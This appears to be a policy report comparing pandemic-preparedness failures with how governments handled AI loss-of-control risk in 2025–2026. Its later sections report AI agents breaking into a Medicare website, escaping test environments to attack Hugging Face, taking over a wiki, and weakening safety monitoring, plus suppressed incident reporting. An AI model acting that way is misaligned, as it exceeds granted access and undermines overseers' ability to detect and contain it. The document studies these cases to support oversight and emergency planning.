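Dahl argues that leaders seldom act without specific warning. The vague paragraph on pandemics in the 2019 US threat assessment supports his thesis. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study from the US intelligence agencies' own university, Proctor (2024) likewise argues that a warning should persuade decision-makers and present them with a distinct choice. But he also describes "exploratory warning", which surveys possible dangers to inform strategy, planning and budgets. A fairly general forecast is enough for that purpose.

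Vague wording helps explain why the annual assessment had so little effect, but officials often did little with specific warnings too. In 2009 mask manufacturers asked the US government to restock a particular product, and it did not. British ministers had estimates of the yearly probability and death toll of pandemic influenza, and they also did little in response.

### Institutions built around adversaries

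The American stockpile is the best evidence that security institutions neglect dangers that don't come from an enemy. From 2015 to 2021, about three-quarters of its product spending went to countermeasures against anthrax and smallpox, and 0.1 percent went to protective equipment.

Britain is the best evidence against this explanation. For more than a decade, its planners ranked influenza as the most serious civil emergency, yet the country had no system for mass testing. Research done for military purposes can also produce useful medicine, because armies lose soldiers to disease. *Reforming the innovation system to deliver affordable medicines* credits US military research with vaccines for yellow fever, tetanus, influenza and viral hepatitis, among others.

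### No lead agency with money and authority

In the Crimson Contagion exercise, HHS led the response but could not assign work to other departments or pay them for it. The British health department was responsible for pandemic preparedness but could not make the Home Office build quarantine facilities. The two governments had the same problem even though they are organized very differently.

The CDC was clearly responsible for the American COVID-19 test and had the authority to make it, but it did the job badly, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from filling the gap. Unclear responsibility therefore does not explain every failure. Putting one agency in charge can make matters worse if nobody else is allowed to do the same work.

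This explanation also leaves open why presidents and legislators did not provide the money and authority. Voters may have given them little reason to.

### Voters and disaster spending

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each, across 3,141 counties. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. Counties differ in many ways that affect how they vote, so the researchers compared each county with itself over time and allowed for nationwide changes in each election year.

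Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points, which works out to roughly $27,000 in relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet raising preparedness spending by 1 percent, or about $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next four-year election cycle. Each dollar saved $7.37 over that period, and about $15 in all once Healy and Malhotra included later years. These figures are averages, and an extra dollar would save less if officials had already paid for the most urgent projects. Still, the government was spending about 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness, at $3.05 billion a year against $195 million.

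Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for the voters' behavior. Voters ignored even projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so the common explanation that a president's successor gets the credit for long projects does not fully account for it. The form of the spending mattered more, since direct payments to individuals won votes while relief that benefited a whole community, such as clearing debris, did not.

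Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that this study measured votes and didn't ask people what they wanted. In their own national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, even at the cost of higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as others. Gilens and his colleagues suspect that voters rarely hear about prevention, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief.

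Both studies could be right. If voters like prevention but seldom notice it, a president who pays for it gains no votes. Publicity could help if voters overlook prevention, but it would do little if they oppose it.

Applying either study to the stockpile takes some guesswork. Healy and Malhotra's preparedness data covered floods, fires and storms, not epidemics. And officials bought anthrax vaccine year after year, even though voters presumably noticed it no more than they noticed masks.

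### Fading attention and the last outbreak

American interest in disease rose after the anthrax letters, H1N1 and Ebola, but fell again each time. The clearest example is the respirators the government used in 2009, which Congress paid for with emergency funding that it never renewed.

Anthrax vaccine is again an exception. Officials were still buying it almost 20 years after the 2001 letter attacks, because Congress had created a dedicated fund, the government had formally declared anthrax a threat, and the supply depended on federal orders. South Korea also retained a lesson after public attention moved on. It changed its law on emergency tests after MERS in 2015, and officials used the new power in January 2020.

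A law does not always have this effect. Congress required a permanent White House pandemic office in 2022, but by mid-2025 it had no staff. The office depended on a president willing to hire people every year, whereas the South Korean power required almost no upkeep until officials needed it.

Planning for the last outbreak worked much better for South Korea than for Britain. Britain based its figure of 200 deaths from a new disease on SARS. South Korea planned around its last outbreak, MERS, and was partly lucky, because MERS and COVID-19 both called for testing and tracing. But its planners also chose a more flexible remedy, since a quick way to approve tests is useful against almost any new pathogen.

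### The leaders in office

President Trump had clear warnings in February and March 2020, and his administration was slow to ask for money. His choices explain much of the delay in those months but much less of what came before. The stockpile went without replacement masks for seven years under Obama and three under Trump. Presidents of both parties closed White House health offices, and British planning had the same gaps under three prime ministers.

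The table rates how much each explanation contributes to five of the failures. The ratings are judgments.

| Explanation | Masks not replaced after 2009 | Exercise findings left unfixed | British planning | US testing failure | White House delay in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague warnings | Little | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Focus on adversaries | Much | Little | Some | Little | Little |
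| No lead agency with money and authority | Some | Much | Much | Some | Some |
| Voters | Some | Little | Unclear | Little | Little |
| Fading attention | Much | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Planning for the last outbreak | Little | Little | Much | Some | Some |
| Leaders in office | Little | Some | Some | Some | Much |

The lack of a lead agency with money and authority is the only cause that contributed to all five failures. It is also easier for a government to fix in advance than voters' attention or a president's character. Defense research on vaccines shows what an agency with both money and authority could do.

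### The defense research behind rapid vaccines

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for risky research that might help the US military. It wanted to protect troops from unfamiliar diseases and biological attacks, and in 2011 its ADEPT program began funding vaccines made from genetic material.

Many older vaccines contain a weakened pathogen or a piece of one, which trains the immune system to recognize the pathogen. DARPA wanted to deliver genetic instructions instead, so that the body's cells would make the piece. Manufacturers could then make a vaccine for a new disease by changing the instructions, while keeping most of the production process the same.

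In October 2013 DARPA awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, then a little-known company working on messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins in cells. Moderna (2013) said the aim was to develop drugs that would make the body produce antibodies against known and unknown diseases, including engineered ones. The company later used the same technology for its COVID-19 vaccine, which US regulators authorized in December 2020.

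According to National Defense Magazine, ADEPT wound down around 2013, and DARPA had no vaccine programs when the pandemic began. But unlike stockpiled masks, the technology did not expire, and companies had commercial reasons to keep improving it.

A later DARPA program, the Pandemic Prevention Platform, was more ambitious. Nextgov's *DARPA's Pandemic Prevention Platform* (2021) describes its goal as producing a new vaccine or antibody treatment within 60 days of a new threat. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 antibody treatment in November 2020, about ten months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was fast by past standards but much longer than the 60-day goal.

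DARPA deserves only part of the credit for mRNA vaccines. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* traces them to decades of work on stabilizing mRNA and on the fatty particles that carry it into cells. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a civilian institute, developed the version of the virus's spike protein that Moderna used, according to Drug Discovery & Development. The German company BioNTech and its partner Pfizer also had an mRNA vaccine, which American regulators authorized a week before Moderna's. The world would therefore probably have had an mRNA vaccine in 2020 without DARPA's grant to Moderna, though with fewer doses.

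HHS had a comparable research agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006 to turn promising research into usable vaccines, drugs and tests. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* reports that BARDA supported more than 130 COVID-19 partnerships.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the Trump administration started Operation Warp Speed to produce and deliver COVID-19 vaccines quickly. HHS and the Department of Defense ran it together. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, was its chief scientific adviser, and General Gustave Perna, who had led the Army's main supply command, was chief operating officer.

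The Defense Department mostly contributed contracting and logistics. Army contracting officers, who were used to very large purchases, signed many of the agreements with vaccine companies. Military staff helped manufacturers get scarce equipment and raw materials, and the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions. Military planners also worked with the CDC and a commercial distributor on delivering doses to the states.

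Vaccine companies normally wait for good results from a small trial before paying for a larger one, and build up production only near the end. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* explains that the program's federal funding let companies run some of these stages at the same time. The government also took on much of the financial risk by ordering doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. BARDA committed about $955 million to Moderna alone, and the total federal contract with the company was worth about $1.5 billion.

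DARPA's program and Operation Warp Speed each had someone responsible for the task, an adequate budget, and a definite product, all of which pandemic preparedness usually lacked. Officials could tell whether they were succeeding by testing a vaccine in a trial, but it is much harder to check whether coordination has improved.

These conditions were not enough by themselves, because the CDC's test also had an owner and a definite product. The CDC had only one test, whereas Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines, and when the one from Sanofi and GSK was delayed, the others went ahead.

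Vaccination also went less well after Operation Warp Speed handed over the doses. By the end of 2020 the program had distributed more than 12 million doses, but states, hospitals and pharmacies had given people only about 3 million of them. Unlike DARPA's research, the program began after the pandemic did, with emergency money that no one would have provided in 2019.

### Hindsight bias and the dangers that never came

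Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. It is a serious problem for any history of ignored warnings, because the historian already knows which warning to look for. Ikani notes that signs of trouble are often weak or lost among many others. The January 2019 paragraph on pandemics was one of dozens of warnings in the same document.

Many warnings never come true. In 1976 the US government feared a new swine influenza and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the program after reports that some recipients had developed a rare paralysis. Experts have worried about H5N1 bird flu for more than 20 years, but it has not spread easily between people. No large anthrax or smallpox attack has occurred either. If one had occurred in 2020, critics might now fault officials for spending so much on masks.

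Money spent on one danger is also unavailable for others. A government that spent $700 million a year on each of 20 dangers would spend $14 billion a year, and would probably never use most of the preparations. It is fairer to judge officials by whether preparation was worth its cost given the information they had, because the arrival of a pandemic does not prove that they should have prepared more.

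### When preparation pays

An expected-loss calculation compares the yearly cost of a preparation with the average yearly loss it prevents. Preparation pays if

p × L × r > C

where p is the yearly probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of that loss that the preparation would prevent, and C is its yearly cost.

Suppose, for example, that an N95 respirator costs a dollar and lasts five years. Ignoring storage, maintaining a stockpile of 85 million, the number the government used in 2009, would cost $17 million a year. Maintaining 3.5 billion, the estimated need in a severe pandemic, would cost $700 million a year. Let p be 1 percent, based on one severe pandemic in about a century.

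The loss is harder to choose, and using COVID-19's would reintroduce hindsight. An analyst in 2015 could have used the Congressional Budget Office's earlier estimate that severe influenza would kill two million Americans and cut national output by about 5 percent, or $0.9 trillion in 2015. US agencies then valued preventing a death at roughly $9 million, so the deaths would add $18 trillion. For comparison, The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026) reports an estimate that COVID-19 may cost the world more than $50 trillion in output between 2020 and 2030. The US loss in the table is a quarter of that, about the country's share of the world economy.

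| Basis for the loss | Loss (L) | Expected loss per year | Share the 85 million masks must prevent | Share the 3.5 billion masks must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 information, output only | $0.9 trillion | $9 billion | 0.19% | 7.8% |
| 2015 information, output and deaths | $18.9 trillion | $189 billion | 0.009% | 0.37% |
| COVID-19, output only | $12.5 trillion | $125 billion | 0.014% | 0.56% |

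Replacing the 2009 masks looks worthwhile in every row of the table. Even without counting deaths, the masks only had to prevent about one five-hundredth of the economic loss to justify their cost, which is plausible if they kept some nurses and doctors at work in the worst weeks. The case for the full stock is weaker. It would have to prevent 7.8 percent of the economic loss, which would be hard to do with masks alone, but it looks like a good purchase once deaths are included.

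The result depends heavily on how likely the danger is. If its yearly chance is one in 10,000, the shares in the table rise a hundredfold, and even the small stock would have to prevent 19 percent of the output loss on the top row. Preparations that work against several dangers have a larger expected benefit. If the same laboratories would help equally against three unrelated diseases that are equally likely and damaging, the expected benefit is about three times as large for the same cost.

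Buying the masks can be good for the country without benefiting the president who buys them. At 1 percent a year, the chance of a severe pandemic during a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent. The president therefore has about a 96 percent chance of leaving office before a severe pandemic occurs.

### Did COVID-19 break the pattern?

Cyprus Mail's *World in no better place to fight pandemics than before Covid* (2022) reports that an independent panel set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) found the world no better prepared in 2022 than in 2019. This early assessment suggests that COVID-19 may not have had a more lasting effect than SARS, H1N1 or Ebola, even though it was a far larger shock.

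The most recent broad review is *A World on the Edge* (2026), by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to assess readiness independently. The board studied six international health emergencies from the past decade and found that outbreaks were becoming more frequent and more damaging, and that investment had not kept up with the risk. International health aid had fallen to its lowest level since 2009. Mpox vaccines took 24 to 27 months to reach affected poor countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The board blamed the slow access on limited manufacturing capacity, export restrictions and delayed financing, among other causes. It also warned of "equity fatigue", a growing belief that sharing vaccines fairly is too difficult or too politically damaging.

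These findings are more direct evidence about harm than about readiness, because the 2026 report concentrates on the effects of emergencies. Some of the delay may reflect lower urgency, since mpox is much milder than COVID-19 was in 2020. The WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, but better detection may explain part of the increase.

Governments have agreed on new rules but have not finished them. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but countries cannot sign it until they settle how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines that result. On October 12, 2026, the UN General Assembly approved a nonbinding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to three (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026). The United States, Argentina and Israel voted against it. In a July draft from the United Nations (2026),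 governments said they remained concerned that the world was "still insufficiently prepared".

The United States has reversed some of its own progress. It has left the WHO and cut research on infectious diseases, according to Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now*. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ended nearly $500 million in funding for mRNA vaccine research. Madad argues in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that this puts millions of lives at risk. The cut looks more like a choice by particular leaders than a result of fading attention, since mRNA vaccines were among the best-known products of the pandemic.

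Britain has done more to retain what it learned, with a new strategy that includes mass testing and a large national exercise. The American stockpile also held far more masks after the pandemic than before it. COVID-19 left some lasting preparations, but funding and political interest still fell again within about five years.

Progress on pandemic preparedness may soon be harder to track. The monitoring board's mandate ends in 2026, and Health Policy Watch's *UN member states have an unmissable responsibility to better protect us* warns that nothing may replace it. Another international group, which tracks progress toward having tests, drugs and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat, is due to close in early 2027.

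## How governments handle AI loss-of-control risk in 2025 and 2026

American, European and British officials now write about losing control of AI, but they use the phrase for very different events, which would need different government plans. In some documents it can mean that an AI system did something its operator had not asked for, while in others it means a disaster that nobody can reverse.

### Three grades of loss of control

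Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behavior, tried to separate these meanings in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). For the full report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works by academics, policy institutes and governments and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They derived three grades by comparing the scenarios' severity (how many people would be harmed, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it would be to stop the harm once it began). The examples in the table are hypothetical. An "agent" is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on its own, for instance by browsing websites or running programs.

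| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | An agent enters a website it has no permission to use |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | Agents spread through hospital networks, and engineers need weeks to remove them |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible | Human extinction |

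The border between the first two grades is roughly the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an emergency as a national one. This is practical because officials already use that threshold for other dangers. The border between the last two is less satisfactory, because Stix and her colleagues left out scenarios in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own future. They considered these scenarios too uncertain to rate, but such an outcome would be irreversible and has no clear place among the three grades.

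Definitions of loss of control vary widely. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by AI safety experts, reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". An agent that entered a website without permission and then finished its task would qualify under the bill but not under the consensus. Stix and colleagues worry that people will stop listening if officials raise the alarm over every small failure, but that officials will miss the early signs if they wait for a catastrophe.

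Apollo's researchers also argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one AI system has enough ability, resources and permissions that a single malfunction could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. They think such a malfunction would eventually happen unless countermeasures kept preventing it, because no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults.

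The weak point in this argument is the word "eventually", because its force depends on probabilities that the researchers deliberately did not give. If the yearly chance of such a malfunction is 1 percent, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the yearly chance is one in 10,000, the chance over a century is about 1 percent. The argument is a reason to prepare, but a government cannot use it to decide how much to spend. The researchers' immediate advice is useful at either probability. They recommend restricting where advanced systems operate, which tools those systems can use, and what they have authority to do.

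### The risk in official documents

The U.S. Intelligence Community's March 2026 threat assessment had about a page on AI and no longer had a section on health. The agencies wrote that it was essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines" and that some military and intelligence uses needed careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Most of the page was about competition, including the advantage of moving first, the importance of advanced chips, and China's aim to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030.

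As with pandemics in 2019, the agencies gave no probability for a loss of control and no signs that one was approaching. This is partly because they study foreign threats, while many leading AI developers are American. They also finished collecting information on March 14, before the incidents of the following summer.

Officials also disagree about what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three common views: that AI is overhyped, that it is a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and that it may lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. Someone who holds the second view could reasonably treat rivalry with China as the main issue. Loss of control is also hard to fit into security planning, where risk is often estimated by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Weak oversight of a powerful AI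 system is a vulnerability that could turn the system itself into a threat.

European and Californian rules go further by setting out actions for companies to take. The EU published a code of practice in 2025 to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with its AI Act. The table compares the code with other official texts. Its entries on the code, the Californian law and the Senate bill draw on Stix and colleagues.

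| Document | Treatment of loss of control | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| US threat assessment, March 2026 | A short statement that humans must stay in control | Nothing directly |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | A "systemic risk", not necessarily irreversible | Companies under the code assess and reduce the risk |
| California Senate Bill 53, 2025 | A type of "critical safety incident" | Developers of the most advanced models identify, respond to and report incidents |
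| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | An adverse incident, broadly defined | The Department of Energy would evaluate how likely it is |
| British principles, November 2026 | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | A starting point for international talks |

Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic, or long-running, risk. It scored pandemics for likelihood and impact but gave AI no score of its own. Britain's strongest warning about AI came later, outside the register.

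### The British warning of November 2026

The AI Security Institute is a research organization within Britain's science department. Rishi Sunak's government set it up in 2023 to test advanced models. On November 29, 2026, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

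Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published all of it that afternoon. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he went a little beyond the passages he quoted. The directors had called it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement, but Burnham told the committee that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributes Burnham's remark to the letter.

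The warning reached the head of government and the public within about a day, much faster than most of the pandemic warnings traveled. It is still a strategic warning, because the quoted passages describe a trend without giving a date, a probability or a particular system to watch.

Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the response. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself. He also proposed four principles for an agreement among the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027:

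- People can direct AI systems, notice when something is going wrong, and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These are aims for a negotiation, and for now Burnham is asking companies to cooperate. He offered them independent testing by the institute and told the committee that experts might work inside the companies. Liam Byrne, a member of Parliament who questioned him, saw a difficulty with relying on goodwill, saying that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not answer that point directly, but said he had been speaking to the companies,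 including Anthropic, and that people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene.

Burnham's committee has an advantage over the ministerial subcommittee that once oversaw British pandemic planning, because a prime minister can settle disputes between departments. But it could lapse as the subcommittee did, because a committee that depends on one person's interest may not survive that person's departure.

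### American access to new models

The main US government body for testing AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of one model at the government's request. In October an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

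The government has therefore shown that it can stop a release, which is more power than Britain has claimed, but it is much less clear how it decides when to do so. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials use their early access to look for signs of loss of control, or what they would do if they found any.

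Access before release also comes too late for some accidents. The best-documented incident of 2026 involved an agent that OpenAI was using internally.

### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare site.

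Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November. The last row of the table uses the date of the first news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the site | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has a record of the incident | 54 |
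| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the site has a security weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| By September 24 | The public learns of it | 97 |

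OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. The company seems not to have known about the breach for much of that time. Its staff found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The 29 days between August 12 and September 10 are harder to defend, because the security team already had the incident on record. OpenAI's staff told Services Australia that they had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept any continuing access, and they offered to brief the agency and provide evidence.

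The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for reporting security problems, which staff checked once a day. They handled the message as a routine report of a website vulnerability. The country's AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear, though it had the most obvious reason to know. Services Australia also appears not to have detected the intrusion on its own, since its staff began investigating only after they read the email.

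Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The government formed a taskforce, ordered its agencies to carry out a rapid review, and plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

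The breach was a deviation on Apollo's scale. It did little known damage, and nobody had to fight to stop it. But the scale does not measure how long an incident goes unnoticed. For almost two months, neither the company nor the agency seems to have known about the breach, and a more harmful agent would have had the same time to act before anyone tried to contain it.

### How OpenAI reports incidents

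The Medicare case was one of several. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later published a technical report on the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report found that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments, including an alert from a monitoring tool on June 27. The agents had also reached systems belonging to users of other services.

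Another group of agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

OpenAI says it had no suitable procedure for the wiki incident. It had treated misalignment, meaning AI behavior that conflicts with what its developers intend, mostly as a research question and described it in technical publications. The Hugging Face attack was clearly a security breach, so staff followed their usual plan for one. The wiki incident fit neither category well. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. This plausibly explains how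 a company could fail to report an incident, but it does not settle whether executives also wanted to keep it quiet.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, announced a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing these cases. The company published six reports the same day, all on behavior from the previous six months. By mid-October Fortune had counted 19 published cases. Later that month ABC News reported two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

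These reports give governments far more information than they had in the spring. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. Publishing its failures also puts the company at a disadvantage, because it looks worse than a developer that has just as many and doesn't disclose them. A legal duty on all developers to publish theirs would remove that disadvantage.

Governments have few other ways to find out about AI incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of them. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), has an AI-written summary and a classification based on a press article. The monitor is useful for counting known incidents, but it cannot reveal one that a company has not disclosed.

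Official testing can also produce incidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet in unintended ways during cybersecurity tests by outside organizations, including Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had allowed internet access and reduced the safeguards to make the test resemble a real attack. OpenAI said these conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Realistic tests are more informative than artificial ones, but they need stronger containment.

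The contents of an incident report matter as well as its timing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, recommends what incident reports should contain and which records developers should keep for investigators. The second recommendation is supported by the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered only because it still had records of what its agents had done.

### Plans for an emergency

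Reporting an incident is of limited use if nobody has decided what to do next. In July 2025, the policy research organization RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report found that governments had no common framework for analyzing or responding to a loss of control. Experts did not agree on which AI abilities would make loss of control possible or which warning signs mattered most. There was also no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response.

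Detecting a loss of control depended mainly on developers, who tested models before release and monitored them afterward, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in a test than in real use, and models that anyone can download and modify are harder to monitor. Ordinary cybersecurity tools might not contain a system, especially one that had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

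Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on a definition and on criteria for detection, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who disclose problems. They also wanted developers to write and regularly practice procedures for escalating an incident. Some of this has begun, as California has a reporting law and OpenAI has its voluntary framework. The wiki incident is a good argument for protecting employees, because it became public through journalists rather than an official channel.

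Governments have made less visible progress on emergency planning. Burnham's November 30 announcement did not include an exercise or name a department to take charge if people lost control of an AI system. The new Cabinet committee could choose one, but its stated purpose is the broader one of making use of AI's opportunities while managing it safely. Australia set up its taskforce and review after the breach.

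The most specific British measure is a proposed 24-hour deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. The cybersecurity bill containing it is before Parliament and covers data centers and essential services such as health, energy and water. As of November 30, the government had promised only to review whether the bill should apply to its own services, so it might not cover a breach of a government website like the Australian one. The deadline also would not speed up the discovery of breaches, which can take weeks.

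Britain has set aside money, but not specifically for loss-of-control risk. The latest budget provides £500 million, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review, for testing advanced AI, for cyber defenses that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and local councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to each purpose. Two of the three are mainly defenses against attacks, which are the immediate pressure on ministers. Burnham told the committee that Britain's cybersecurity center had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that he believed AI had helped someone attack the work and pensions department that month. Better defenses would also make it harder for an AI agent outside its developer's control to break in, but they would not help the developer notice the loss of control or stop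 the agent.

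## What the pandemic record implies for AI, and where the comparison fails

Governments have so far written more about losing control of AI than they have done to prepare for it. The pandemic record suggests that this is normal and may not correct itself. Step by step, the argument from pandemics to AI is:

1. For about two decades, national security institutions named a pandemic as a serious danger.
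2. Their governments did not prepare in proportion to it.
3. The main reasons were general and had little to do with disease as such.
4. The same reasons apply to loss of control of AI.
5. Governments will therefore probably under-prepare for loss of control too.

An analogy like this can make its conclusion likely but cannot prove it.

### Did governments neglect a danger they had named?

The claim that warnings preceded the pandemic is hard to dispute, and some of those warnings covered the weakness of the preparations. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee, officials and experts had cautioned for decades that gaps in planning and a failure to adapt past responses to new threats would hamper the next response. British officials also ranked the dangers they faced and put influenza at the top. That ranking is harder to dismiss than a mention in a list, since naming dangers is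 easy and US intelligence agencies named dozens in 2019 alone.

It is harder to say what preparation "in proportion" would have been. Replacing the masks used in 2009 looks clearly worth about $17 million a year, but the case for stockpiling 3.5 billion is less certain. The claim of neglect is safest for low-cost measures, such as enforcing the agreement on who briefs the White House or arranging backup laboratories in case the CDC's test failed.

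Hindsight also affects the choice of example. Someone who started with anthrax instead would find a danger that officials named and then spent heavily on. Governments prepare for some of the dangers they name and neglect others, so the argument about AI depends on which group loss of control belongs to.

### Were the causes peculiar to disease?

Some of them were. Masks expire, hospitals kept little spare stock, and security officials tended to see health as another department's job.

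Other causes also appear in emergencies unrelated to disease. American voters rewarded relief from floods, fires and storms but not preparedness for them. Chatham House describes a similar lapse in cybersecurity. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It exploited a known software flaw that had a fairly simple fix. More than a third of the trusts that run Britain's public health services found files locked, and some shut down their own systems because they "had not received central advice early enough". The attack cost the health service £92 million. Afterward Britain centralized its response to cyber emergencies, much as South Korea had changed its testing law after MERS.

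The financial crisis of 2007–08 shows the value of existing authority. Central banks and finance ministries did not prevent it, but they acted quickly once it began because they already had experts, legal powers and money. Chatham House concludes that the crisis mainly strengthened institutions that already existed. Chatham House chose its cases for their differences, so they cannot show how common each outcome is, but they suggest that a lack of authority causes trouble well beyond health.

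### Which causes does AI share?

At least three of the causes also apply to AI. Official warnings about AI are general, with no date or probability. Officials think mainly about adversaries, such as China and hackers. Responsibility for loss of control is also unclear. *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, a guest article by the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil in Georgetown Security Studies Review, pointed out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not make clear which agency, if any, should examine loss of control. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration has not publicly settled the question.

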